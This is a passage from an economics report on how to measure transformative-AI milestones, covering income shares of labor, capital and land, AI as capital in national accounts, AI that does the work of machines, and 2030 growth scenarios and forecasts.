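The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimated the American depreciation figure, and Trammell and Korinek cite the estimate for natural resources. Taxes on production made up another 7 percent of GDI. The last three rows and the income of the self-employed made up the remaining 25 percent.

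Official accounts don't break down that 25 percent this way because they sort income by legal form, such as interest or corporate profits, rather than by what earned it. If the bakery owns its shop and has no competitor, its profit includes the return on the oven, the rent of the plot and the extra it can charge for bread.

Economists who want to separate the return on capital from profit due to market power have to assume a normal return and treat what is left as profit. The result depends heavily on the assumed return. At 5 percent, the toy economy's 300 units of capital earn 15 units, which leaves 5 units of extra profit. At 6.5 percent, the net return that Korinek and colleagues assume, capital earns 19.5 units and only half a unit is left. Their model doesn't need this split because it has a single kind of capital, worth about 3.5 times annual output, that receives everything labor doesn't.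 About 17 of the toy economy's 40 units of non-labor income would then be depreciation and 23 would be net return, with nothing listed separately for land or market power.

Housing income mixes nearly all of these categories. American homeowners in effect paid themselves $2.5 trillion in rent in 2025, according to BEA's *Personal consumption expenditures*, more than three times the $777 billion that tenants paid, according to a companion BEA series. In 2024 this imputed rent was $2.37 trillion, or about 8 percent of GDP, but the owners' net income from these homes was only $790 billion, according to BEA's *Rental income of persons with capital consumption adjustment*. The other two thirds covered costs such as depreciation, mortgage interest, property tax and repairs. The $790 billion is a return on both the house and the land under it. If a quarter of all imputed rent paid for land, that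 part would equal 2 percent of GDP.

### Does any of this income pay for work?

One view is that non-labor income pays for ownership. Someone who inherits a bakery and moves abroad still receives its profits without ever baking a loaf. Owners would go on collecting this income even if AI learned to do everything that people do, so on this view a measure of what AI can do should leave it out. Restrepo similarly defines AGI as the ability to create computer systems that can do all the work people currently do, which excludes the baking done by an oven.

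The opposite view is that a bakery pays for an oven because the oven bakes, even though the money goes to the oven's owner. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, either labor or capital can do each task, and companies use whichever is cheaper. Grinding flour remained a task after millstones took it over from people with hand tools. A measure that leaves out what machines do therefore understates how much of production AI could take over. Korinek and colleagues include machine work in their model of production, but their measure of AI's reach gives weight only to the tasks that people did in 2024.

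The two views disagree less than they seem to, because every payment has both a recipient and a purpose. For example, the owner of an oven receives money for owning it, and the bakery pays that money to get bread baked. A milestone depends on whether AI could serve the same purpose instead, and the answer is different for a crane, a field and a patent.

### A crane, a field and a patent

Suppose a builder hires a crane with an operator for $1,000 a day, of which $400 is the operator's pay and $600 is for the crane. The operator and the crane together do the work of lifting steel, but a measure based on labor income counts only the $400 and leaves out the $600.

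An AI that operates the crane replaces only the operator's $400 of the $1,000, because the work still needs the crane. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* models production as requiring both machines that carry out physical actions and a person or an AI to operate them. Crediting the AI with the full $1,000 would overstate its contribution by a factor of 2.5. To replace the crane's $600 as well, AI would have to make the crane unnecessary, perhaps with a building method that needs less lifting.

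National accounts won't separate the AI's part from the rest of the machine. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, which sets out how statisticians should record AI, discusses a farmer who buys an autonomous tractor. The farmer has bought a tractor with AI embedded in it, not a tractor and an AI. Likewise, if a self-driving crane costs $900 a day, the accounts will show $900 for a crane. To find the AI's part, one has to subtract the $600 a day that an ordinary crane costs, which leaves $300.

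Suppose a farmer rents a field for $10,000 a year. If AI did all the plowing, sowing and harvesting, the farmer would still owe $10,000. If the farmer had inherited the field, nobody would collect rent, but the work would be the same. The landlord can charge rent because good fields are scarce. If a growing city nearby doubled the rent, the field would take no more work to farm.

Soil holds up plants and stores water, and an indoor farm could do this instead. People build indoor farms, so this is the same case as the crane. In practice, land is hard to separate from what people build on it, because part of a field's rent may pay for drains and fences.

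Patents are the most confusing case. Suppose a company sells a pill for $10 that costs $1 to make. When the patent expires, competitors sell the same pill for $1. Patients get the same treatment and making the pill takes the same work, so the other $9 of the original price didn't pay for any task done that year.

In a sense the $9 paid for research, since nobody would have funded the research without the prospect of high prices. But the company paid its researchers years earlier, and their wages were part of labor compensation at the time. An AI as good at chemistry as those researchers would take over research that earns wages today. It wouldn't take over the $9, though it might well find a rival drug that forced the price down.

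National accountants treat the company's knowledge as a produced asset, like an oven. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts cites the standard definition, under which knowledge counts as such an asset if legal or other protection restricts its use and so lets its developers profit from it. The monopoly is therefore part of what makes the knowledge an asset, and the accounts don't separate the ordinary return on research from profit due to market power.

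These cases support counting machine services as work but leaving out land and market power. In the toy economy, human work is 60 units, and depreciation and the return on capital add at most 30, for a total of at most 90. Half of all work would then be at most 45 units, compared with 30 on the wage base and 50 on the output base.

Ninety is probably still too high, because the 30 units include buildings. An AI that did every paid job in the United States would leave unchanged most of the 8 percent of GDP that is counted as rent homeowners pay themselves.

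### Why AI's own earnings are capital income

An AI system may do the same work as a bookkeeper, but it can't receive a wage. National accounts count only people's pay as labor compensation, so they record the income from the system's work as going to its owner.

The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts classifies AI as a type of computer software, which makes it a produced asset. It recommends that countries list AI separately within software where this is useful. The rules for software then determine whose asset it is:

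- If the bakery buys a license to use the AI for several years and takes on the risks and rewards of ownership, the AI is the bakery's asset, and what it earns is part of the bakery's capital income.
- If the bakery pays a monthly fee without a long-term contract, it is buying a service. The AI is the AI company's asset, and so are its earnings.
- If the bakery builds its own AI, statisticians estimate what it would sell for, or failing that, add up what it cost to make. They leave out the cost of preparing training data, because they may already have counted the data as an asset in its own right.

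Some of an AI company's revenue goes to engineers' pay and electricity bills, so not all of it is capital income. But the bookkeeper's pay doesn't all become engineers' pay, because a working system can serve a thousand bakeries with few additional staff.

A general-purpose AI model probably loses value faster than ordinary software, because it has to compete with newer models. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about 94 percent a year. An AI system that improves with experience may be an exception. The working group expects AI to depreciate differently from other software for this reason, and gives the example of a clothing service whose AI gradually learns what each customer likes.

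Because AI counts as capital, income shifts from labor to capital when an AI takes over a person's task. Korinek and colleagues point out that labor loses the task's entire wage bill, however little the company saves by switching. If people earn 6 units for handling the toy bakery's invoices, payroll and orders, and an AI does the same work for 5.9, the bakery saves 0.1, but labor income falls by 6 and capital income rises by 5.9.

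A more useful AI lowers the labor share less. The next table uses their exact formula for an AI that takes over tasks earning a tenth of all wages. It assumes an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, no new tasks for people, and enough new capital to keep the price of capital unchanged.

| Fall in the cost of the tasks | Labor share afterward (percent) | Rise in the average wage (percent) |
|---|---|---|
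| Almost none | 54.0 | 0 |
| 36 percent | 55.2 | 4.5 |
| 90 percent | 58.1 | 15.8 |

In every row, the same tasks move from people to AI. If AI makes those tasks much cheaper, companies spend less on them and more on the work people still do, which restores part of labor's share. An AI barely cheaper than the bookkeeper doesn't have this effect. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation". If capital is also scarce, its price rises and the average wage can fall.

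A large fall in the labor share is weak evidence of impressive AI, because it could happen if employers gave a lot of work to systems that are only slightly cheaper than people.

### Land after labor

Once AI can do every job, labor no longer limits how much the economy can produce. The obvious candidates for the new limit are things that neither people nor AI can make more of.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, asks which inputs will become more important in such an economy, partly by looking at history. In an agrarian economy, land was the bottleneck because its supply limited how many people it could feed. Labor was reproducible over a few generations, since a better harvest led to more people. Land was therefore very valuable and labor wasn't.

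The industrial economy reversed this. Companies could build more machines but not more workers, so labor became the bottleneck and wages rose. As a result, according to Korinek's summary of this research, living standards in advanced economies have grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. AI and robots would make labor reproducible again, in factories and data centers. Computers, robots and human work might then become cheap relative to energy, food and housing, and the owners of land and raw materials could receive a larger share of the economy's income.

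Trammell and Korinek put a fixed input into a growth model and call it land for short:

output = A × (combined machines and labor)^α × land^(1 − α)

Here A is the level of technology, land receives a share 1 − α of income, and machines and labor together receive α. (One sentence in their paper has the two shares the wrong way around.) Their growth formula follows in three steps:

1. After full automation, machines can replace people completely, so the combined input grows as fast as the number of machines.
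2. If the economy always invests the same fraction of its output, the number of machines eventually grows as fast as output.
3. Output growth is therefore technology growth plus α times output growth. Solving for output growth gives:

output growth = technology growth ÷ land's share of income

This is the textbook formula from the discussion of growth milestones, with land in place of labor. After full automation, if land's share is 5 percent, technology growth of 1 percent a year leads to output growth of 20 percent. If land's share were 20 percent, output growth would be only 5 percent. In the same model, growth would be 1.5 percent if people still did their current work and capital received a third of income.

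When the model includes land, the economy cannot keep growing just by having machines build more machines, because each additional machine has less land to work with.

The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is exactly one, so land's share never changes. If the elasticity is lower, land eventually stops growth and its share rises toward 100 percent. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. The income share of natural resources is small and hasn't been rising noticeably. People use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface, and the rare-earth metals in electronics are present in small amounts throughout the Earth's crust.

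How soon the economy would reach the limit depends on growth. If energy use grew 20 percent a year along with output, it would use up the 5,000-fold margin in about 47 years. The economy would run short of suitable places for solar panels well before then.

### The ceiling on AI's share of GDP

AI's share of GDP can't include the income that goes to land. If land's share is 5 percent, AI's share can't exceed 95 percent, even if AI does every job and runs every machine.

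In practice the ceiling is lower, because AI isn't the only kind of capital. Trammell and Korinek calculate that full automation would raise capital's share from 33 to 95 percent, but that share includes income from ovens, roads and houses. If AI did all the human work in the toy economy for what people used to charge, and every other share stayed the same, 60 percent of income would go to AI, 30 percent to machines and buildings, 5 percent to land and 5 percent to market power.

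The ceiling can also fall over time. The next table uses a starting land share of 5 percent and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between land and all other inputs.

| Growth in all inputs except land | Growth in output | Land's share (percent) | Ceiling on AI's share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 5 | 95 |
| 10 times | 6.9 times | 34 | 66 |
| 100 times | 16.8 times | 84 | 16 |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 times | 98 | 2 |

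The ceiling falls below half once output has grown tenfold. After that, AI could not meet a milestone of "half of GDP" if this means half of all income, even though it would be doing all the work.

Restrepo concludes the opposite, that computing's share of GDP approaches 100 percent. Restrepo's model leaves out land, and computing power in the model keeps growing. Restrepo suggests that the economy's computing capacity could eventually increase from about 10^21 operations per second to 10^54, which would leave plenty of room for growth. But for physical work, Restrepo treats computing and energy as a single bundle, so the 100 percent would include the income of those who own energy sources.

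In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the share of income that goes to AI software falls to zero after full automation, although it may rise sharply first. Companies can copy software onto any number of computers and robots, so the hardware becomes the bottleneck and nearly all income goes to it. The model leaves out land and energy, which might become bottlenecks for the hardware. So a forecast that AI will receive most of GDP needs to specify whether "AI" means the software, the computers it runs on, or every machine it controls.

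The ceiling applies to what AI itself earns, not to what AI companies earn. An AI company that used its profits to buy farmland and mines would also receive the rent from them, and its published accounts might not separate that rent from its AI income. The company's share of GDP could then exceed the ceiling on AI's share.

Land rents also affect who benefits. Trammell and Korinek find that when land is scarce, wages stagnate in the long run even if new technology helps workers as much as machines. Restrepo argues that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. A family that owns its home would benefit from that, but a tenant with no other property could end up worse off.

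## AI that does the work of machines

In most of the examples so far, AI took over tasks that people do for pay. AI can also save a company machines, buildings or software while its staff carry on as before. It then substitutes for capital, because the company needs less capital to produce the same output. The toy bakery could save capital in three ways:

- AI plans the baking so that the oven is always full, and the same oven bakes more bread.
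- AI takes over from a capital good, such as the program that tracks the bakery's stock, and the bakery stops paying for it.
- AI designs an oven that costs half as much to build.

None of these changes takes work away from the bakery's staff, so a milestone based on labor income would hardly reflect them, no matter how cheap the bread became.

### More output from the same equipment

Google uses a program called Borg to decide which computer in its data centers runs which job. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves search programs by generating variants and testing them, found a better rule for judging how well a machine suits a job. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), this recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. Borg was already making these decisions automatically, so the new rule saved computing resources rather than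 human labor.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a central calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by an average of 23 percent. Human experts had designed the earlier version, so in this case AI outperformed people. A wage-based milestone would count the hours those experts spent on their version, but not the extra work that every chip running the calculation can now do.

Route planning is another mixed case. A delivery company that drives 10 percent fewer miles needs fewer vans and less fuel, but also fewer hours from its drivers, so part of the saving is in wages.

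### Will AI replace packaged software?

The national accounts treat software as capital, so an AI that made a company's software unnecessary would do the work of capital. Investors took this possibility seriously in early 2026. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) reports that an index of software companies' shares fell by about 25 percent in the first quarter.

Fortune (2026) described two versions of investors' fear. Companies might ask an AI model to do the work of their legal or procurement software directly, or they might have AI agents write a custom program. Asking the model directly would eliminate the software, whereas a company with a custom program would still use software that AI had only made cheaper to produce.

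The evidence that companies are building software with AI instead of buying it is mixed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. In it, 32 percent of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. But packaged software rose from 46.3 percent of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6 percent in 2025, while software that companies built for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent.

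Both findings can be true. The survey counts decisions, so skipping a $50 tool counts as much as skipping a $5 million system. Nobody has measured how much spending these decisions displaced, and the investment figures end before 2026.

Malo and colleagues point out another flaw in the investment figures. The Bureau of Economic Analysis values in-house software by what companies pay their developers. Suppose a team that costs $500,000 a year uses AI to write five programs instead of one, and its company cancels $200,000 of subscriptions as a result. The company has more software, but measured investment falls by $200,000.

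Klotz argues that predictions of a collapse in packaged software are overstated. Operating and maintaining a program usually accounts for 60 to 80 percent of its lifetime cost, so even free development would save a company only 20 to 40 percent, though AI can do some of the maintenance too. Klotz expects companies to build mainly simple utilities and the custom applications that set them apart from competitors, and to keep buying systems that regulators inspect or that the business can't run without.

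Software is also an awkward example of capital. An extra copy costs the vendor almost nothing, so a subscription mostly pays for the vendor's programmers, sales staff and profit. A customer that cancels its subscription and uses AI instead may therefore be replacing the vendor's labor. Physical equipment would be a clearer example. If a carmaker could trust an AI simulation of a crash, it would need fewer test tracks and wreck fewer prototypes, although some of its technicians would also lose work.

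### Cheaper capital goods

AlphaEvolve also found redundant logic in the arithmetic circuits of Google's AI chips, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*. Simplifying a circuit takes an engineer's time once, but the saving recurs with every chip Google makes. A wage-based milestone counts only the engineer's time, while an output-based milestone also counts the saving on each chip. That saving may be small, since removing a little logic from one part of a chip may not make the whole chip much cheaper.

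For software, the fall in cost is easier to see. Malo and colleagues report that on Aider, a coding benchmark, the cheapest run that solved at least 60 percent of the tasks cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. A program that a company can rely on costs more than passing a test. In the fall of 2026, for example, the developers of an open-source project called the Craft suite used AI agents to write 12 applications meant to replace products such as Photoshop and Excel. They produced 2.6 million lines of code within 12 days, but in their own plans they rate the typical application as 50 percent ready for real work.

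Cheaper production also doesn't guarantee more use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that the number of new apps across four marketplaces has risen moderately since AI coding tools arrived, but total usage has not risen.

### A 10 percent gain without replacing anyone

The task model of Korinek and colleagues can show what would happen if such savings became large and general. Labor starts with 60 percent of income and capital with 40 percent, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Suppose AI lowers the cost of every task that capital performs by 0.25 in logs, or 22 percent, and doesn't affect any human task. Suppose also that the cost of renting a machine doesn't change, so the whole saving comes from each machine doing more.

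The previous formula for a task's share of spending gives the result in five steps:

1. Spending on machine work falls to 0.40 × e^(−0.25 × 0.5) = 0.353 of the total.
2. Labor receives the rest, so the labor share rises from 0.60 to 0.647.
3. The same formula links labor's share to the wage: 0.647 = 0.60 × wage^0.5. The wage is therefore (0.647 ÷ 0.60)² = 1.163 times its old level, a rise of 16 percent.
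4. Output per worker equals the wage divided by the labor share. It rises by a factor of 1.163 × 0.60 ÷ 0.647 = 1.078, or about 8 percent.
5. TFP rises by about 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. An exact calculation gives 0.094 in logs, which is 9.9 percent.

If all 40 units of non-labor income in the toy economy went to capital, total output would rise from 100 units to 107.8. Workers would receive 69.8 units instead of 60, and capital owners would receive 38.1 instead of 40.

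Output rises by less than TFP because the economy ends up with fewer machines. Each machine does 28 percent more work, but companies want only 22 percent more machine work, since a faster oven is of limited use without more bakers. They therefore need about 5 percent fewer machines. Human work becomes scarcer relative to machine work, so wages rise.

In this example, AI makes no progress toward a wage-based milestone, because it hasn't taken over any task that earned a wage. The AI income share might hardly change either, because companies may pay very little for the AI or, like Google, develop it themselves.

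### Why the labor share can rise

Some people use a falling labor share as a sign that AI is transforming the economy. In this example that test points the wrong way, since the labor share goes up. But the direction depends on the elasticity:

| Elasticity between tasks | TFP gain (percent) | Labor share afterward (percent) | Rise in wages (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.6 | 66.4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 64.7 | 16 |
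| 1 | 10.5 | 60.0 | 18 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 48.6 | 23 |

If the elasticity is above one, companies respond to cheaper machine work by buying so much more of it that capital's share grows. The evidence favors the upper rows. Jones and Tonetti cite an analysis of many earlier studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labor at 0.3 on average, and two recent papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because estimates of the capital-labor elasticity include the effect of tasks moving from people to machines when prices change, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute. They use 0.3 for tasks.

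Wages rise in every row, and this doesn't depend on the particular model. Trammell and Korinek show that if production uses capital and labor with constant returns to scale, and extra capital brings diminishing returns, then making capital more productive can't lower the value of an extra worker. This holds only if the better machines keep doing machine work, because an improved robot that competes with people for their tasks can still push wages down.

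The effects of the two kinds of AI on the labor share can also cancel out. If AI made all machine work 0.25 cheaper and also took over a tenth of human work at a saving of 0.45, the labor share would stay at almost 60 percent, and someone watching only that number would miss both changes. Something like this may have been happening for decades. Jones and Tonetti build on a model by Ben Jones and Liu in which automation raises capital's share while better machines lower it, and these effects can balance.

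### The same gain from replacing people

AI could also raise TFP by 10 percent by replacing people. At a saving of 0.45 per task, the conversion formula implies that it would have to do 0.10 ÷ (0.60 × 0.45) = 37 percent of all human work, weighted by pay, which is about three quarters of the way to a milestone of "half of all wages". The next table compares the two routes. It assumes that AI does the human tasks outright, that the people who did them find other work, and that the rental price of capital stays the same.

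| | AI improves every machine | AI takes over human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TFP gain by the formula (percent) | 10 | 10 |
| Share of base-year wages that AI's tasks earned (percent) | 0 | 37 |
| Labor share afterward (percent) | 65 | 42 |
| Change in the average wage (percent) | +16 | +25 |
| Change in the amount of capital (percent) | −5 | +156 |
| Change in GDP (percent) | +8 | +78 |

The two changes have the same effect on TFP but surprisingly different effects on GDP. AI systems and the computers they run on count as capital, so an economy that automates 37 percent of its human work has to build up two and a half times as much capital as before, which adds a lot to output. A GDP threshold would therefore also miss most of the effect of better machines. A TFP threshold treats both changes equally, which makes it the best of the usual measures for AI that replaces capital.

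Building that much capital would take years, and in the meantime its scarcity would hurt workers. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price. The average wage then falls by about 11 percent when AI takes over the human tasks, because companies compete for scarce computers and machines. When AI improves machines instead, the wage rises by 17 percent, slightly more than before, because companies need less capital and its rental price drops.

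Investment data could easily mislead someone trying to tell the two routes apart. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), AI takes over tasks from people. But when AI improves, companies move investment from ordinary machines and buildings into AI, where the return has risen most, so it may look as if AI were replacing the machines.

### What the model of Korinek and colleagues leaves out

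The worked example applies the equations of Korinek and colleagues to a case that their own scenarios don't cover. In those scenarios, AI lowers the cost of tasks that people did in 2024 and keeps improving at tasks it has newly taken over. The scenarios leave out further improvement in tasks that machines already did before 2024, though Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that such improvement could also help hold up labor's share of income. Their model also has only one kind of capital, so it can't describe a company that buys AI instead of other equipment.

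To include better machines, their formula for the TFP gain needs a second term:

additional gain in TFP ≈ capital share × share of machine tasks improved × log cost saving

In the worked example, this term is 0.40 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.10. That is about three times the 0.032 they calculate for AI's effect on human tasks by 2030 in their middle scenario.

The omission matters most for the forecasts of the labor share. If AI also made existing machine work 0.25 cheaper by 2030, the labor share in the most extreme scenario would fall from 60 percent to about 50 percent instead of 45 percent, ignoring unemployment. The predicted fall would be a third smaller, and the average wage would be much higher.

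A saving of 0.25 on every machine task by 2030 would be hard to achieve, though. Much of the capital stock consists of houses, offices and roads, and AI can do little to reduce the cost of a house that already exists. AlphaEvolve's 0.7 percent is about a thirty-sixth of that saving, and it applies only to one company's computers. On the other hand, machines have improved quickly without AI. Jones and Tonetti put TFP growth in American private business at 1.2 percent a year since 1950 and capital's share of income at 35 percent. They find that nearly all of that growth came from better capital. If all of it did, machines became 1.2 ÷ 0.35 = 3.4 percent more productive each year. At that rate, a saving of 0.25 takes about seven years.

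The two papers also differ on the source of growth, even though Charles Jones is an author of both. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, growth without AI comes from new ideas that make labor about 1.7 percent more productive at every task each year. In the historical estimates of Jones and Tonetti, the improvement came from machines, while people's productivity within tasks and all other sources of TFP growth together contributed about −0.1 percent a year at most. The difference matters little for a forecast of AI's effect on jobs by 2030. For a forecast of growth over several decades, Jones and Tonetti's version is better supported, and it makes AI's effect on machines much harder to ignore.

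### Should it count as transformative?

Definitions based on human work do not count AI that does the work of machines. Karnofsky's wage clause and Davidson's cognitive tasks give no weight to what machines already do. Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative if it makes capital a close enough substitute for labor that capital can drive growth on its own. A better oven would not meet this definition because it does not replace the baker.

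Yet replacing one kind of capital with another can change a great deal. Motor vehicles took over most of the work of horses, which were also capital, and cart drivers became truck drivers. A measure weighted by wages would have counted the work of grooms and stable hands but not that of the horses, so it would have missed most of what trucks and tractors did for transport and farming.

Definitions based on impact would count such AI if its effect were large enough. A 10 percent rise in TFP equals almost ten years of normal progress, which is valuable but far smaller than an industrial revolution. If the rise came within five years, TFP growth would go from 1 percent a year to almost 3 percent, just short of the lowest threshold that Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose.

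Better machines could have a larger effect than this, but the effect is limited at an elasticity of 0.5. Even if all machine work became free, output would rise by only two thirds and wages would reach 2.8 times their old level, because production would still need just as much work from people. Both figures are far short of the twentyfold rise in living standards since the Industrial Revolution, so AI that only did the work of machines could never meet Karnofsky's standard in this model.

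At an elasticity of 2, output could grow without limit once machine work had become 60 percent cheaper, because machines could then produce enough to build more machines without additional workers. But capital would then be driving growth on its own, so this AI would also be transformative by Trammell and Korinek's definition.

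## What forecasts and 2026 data show on each base

Most forecasts of AI's economic effects are useful only for checking output-based milestones. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists fourteen such forecasts. Each gives a figure for extra growth, but none gives a figure for the future labor share, and eight don't discuss it.

One forecast on the list also mixes the two bases. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assumed in 2023 that AI would make cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work was about 60 percent of value added, "as measured by the wage bill". They multiplied the two to get an 18 percent gain in productivity. But if labor receives 60 percent of income, work that earns 60 percent of wages is only 36 percent of value added, and TFP would rise by 0.36 × 0.30 = 10.8 percent. Output per worker could still rise by 18 percent, but only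 after companies added enough capital to match (10.8 ÷ 0.60 = 18).

The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues are easier to check because they give figures for work, wages and output in the same economy.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic Institute published the scenarios in September 2026. They cover only the United States, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
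|---|---|---|---|
| Work within AI's reach (percent of 2024 pay) | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Work done with AI (percent of 2024 pay) | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| GDP compared with no AI (percent) | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| GDP growth over the past year (percent) | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| TFP growth over the past year (percent) | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Average wage compared with no AI (percent) | +0.7 | +2.1 | +9.7 |
| Labor share (percent) | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
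| AI income share (percent of GDP) | 1 | 4 | 12 |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from its equations, and it counts only tasks that AI does without a worker.

In the extreme scenario, AI does "almost half of today's cognitive work", which accounts for 30 percent of all wages. Management, professional, sales and office occupations employ 62.4 percent of American workers, and in this model AI affects only tasks in these occupations. AI therefore does 0.30 ÷ 0.624 = 48 percent of cognitive work.

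Karnofsky's threshold of 50 percent of wages concerns what AI can do, so it should be compared with the work within AI's reach. In the extreme scenario this is exactly 50 percent, but Karnofsky requires more than 50 percent and requires AI to work unaided. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI does 90 percent of its tasks outright and helps a worker with the rest. If the same proportion applies to all the work within its reach, AI could do 45 percent unaided. The unaided share would pass 50 percent around the end of 2030 if it stayed on the same curve.

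This near miss depends on the model's simplifying assumption that everyone earns the same wage before AI arrives. If cognitive workers earned 50 percent more than other workers, they would receive 71 percent of all wages instead of 62.4 percent. AI could then do 51 percent of US work unaided, measured by pay, which would be just enough to pass.

Karnofsky's threshold also applies to world wages. A larger share of workers in poor countries farm, build or cook. An AI that costs as much as an American bookkeeper may also be far too expensive to replace one in India. The share of world wages is therefore probably lower than the American figure, and the extreme scenario probably falls somewhat short of the threshold at the start of 2030.

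On the output base, the extreme scenario easily passes 10 percent growth, but again only for the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output. If the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, world growth would be about 6 percent. Reaching 10 percent would require growth of about 8 percent elsewhere. The US growth rate of 15.4 percent is also for a single year, and the average from mid-2026 to the start of 2030 is about 10 percent a year. US growth would eventually have to slow, because AI in this model can never do more than the 62.4 percent of work that is cognitive.

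The extreme scenario also passes the TFP threshold of three to five times the historical average, while the substantial scenario reaches only 2.3 times. AI's share of income does not come close to half in any scenario.

These results depend on how quickly companies can add computers and other capital. Korinek and colleagues also ran the extreme scenario with scarcer capital, which grows by 1 percent instead of 3 for every 1 percent rise in its rental price, and with unlimited capital at a constant price:

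| Extreme scenario in 2030 | Scarcer capital | Main version | Unlimited capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI (percent) | +21.3 | +32.4 | +43.3 |
| Average wage compared with no AI (percent) | −9.2 | +9.7 | +30.1 |
| Labor share (percent) | 41.2 | 45.2 | 49.1 |

AI does the same work in every column, so a wage-based capability milestone has the same result in each. But the GDP gain is twice as large in the last column as in the first, and the average wage falls in the first column and rises a lot in the last. With scarcer capital, growth in the final year would still be about 11 percent if that year contributes the same share of the total gain as in the main version. Workers' total pay would be about 17 percent lower than without AI, whereas in the main version it hardly changes.

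The scenarios leave out robots that could take over physical work, and AI research that speeds up AI itself. Both omissions make the extreme scenario less extreme than it could be.

### Very capable AI with ordinary growth

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed people between October 2025 and February 2026 about what very capable AI would do to the economy. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

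Respondents gave forecasts for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, and can do years of research in months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use. An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

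This is very close to Karnofsky's wage clause, which the rapid scenario would almost certainly meet. Economists gave the scenario a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title.

Yet if it happened, the experts expected US growth of only around 4 percent a year. The median economist forecast 3.5 percent up to 2050, compared with 2.5 percent in the overall forecast. Economists' 80 percent intervals for growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 percent, which leaves a tenth of the probability above 7 percent. They therefore considered growth of 10 percent very unlikely even with this AI.

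The economists' written explanations included:

- companies take decades to reorganize around a new technology, as they did with electricity and personal computers
- sectors that still depend on human labor hold back the rest
- power plants, chip factories and data centers take years to build
- an aging population, less immigration and trade wars slow growth
- no rich country has ever sustained double-digit growth

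Slow adoption is a good explanation for low growth in 2030 but a weaker one for 2050, because companies would have had twenty more years to put the AI to use. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, by one estimate in Cunningham's list. AI that could plan how companies reorganize, and robots that could install the equipment, should shorten that delay. The aging population is an even weaker explanation, since robots that do most physical work as cheaply as people would make up for missing workers. The lack of precedent is also a weak reason to expect low growth, because no earlier technology could do most of what people do.

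The model of Korinek and colleagues suggests what the economists would have to believe. Suppose that by 2050 employers use AI for half of all human work, weighted by pay, at a tenth of the old cost. This is cautious for the rapid scenario, which covers most tasks. If growth without AI is 2 percent, average growth over the twenty years from 2030 depends mainly on capital:

| Supply of capital | Average GDP growth, 2030–2050 (percent a year) |
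|---|---|
| No more than without AI | 3.4 |
| As in the main version | 7 |
| Unlimited | 8 |

So the median forecast of 3.5 percent makes sense if chips, power and robots stay extremely scarce for two decades, or if employers give AI much less than half of the work. Either is possible, but both at once seem unlikely with AI this cheap and capable. But even unlimited capital doesn't bring growth to 10 percent in this example, because people still do the other half of the work.

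Other models do predict such growth. In GATE, a model from the research organization Epoch AI, world output grows by 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, according to Cunningham's summary. GATE allows investment in computing to exceed 10 percent of world GDP, so capital limits growth much less. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, expects such growth to take longer than the model predicts. In a 2024 model by Korinek and Suh, full automation within 20 years raises growth to 18 percent a year, while wages fall by about 85 percent.

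Taken together, the forecasts include every combination of the two milestones:

| Forecast | Can AI do half of all work, by pay? | Does growth exceed 10 percent a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest and substantial | No | No |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Borderline | Yes, in the United States |
| GATE, with 40 percent of tasks automated | No, if tasks have average pay | Yes |
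| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Yes | Yes |
| Economists surveyed, rapid scenario | Almost certainly | No |

Americans also expect AI's economic effects to lag behind its abilities. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026. The median estimate was that AI could do 44 percent of work by 2030, close to Karnofsky's half, but respondents expected people to use AI for only 40 percent of what it could do. When Korinek and colleagues put each person's answers into their model, the median growth rate was 5.3 percent.

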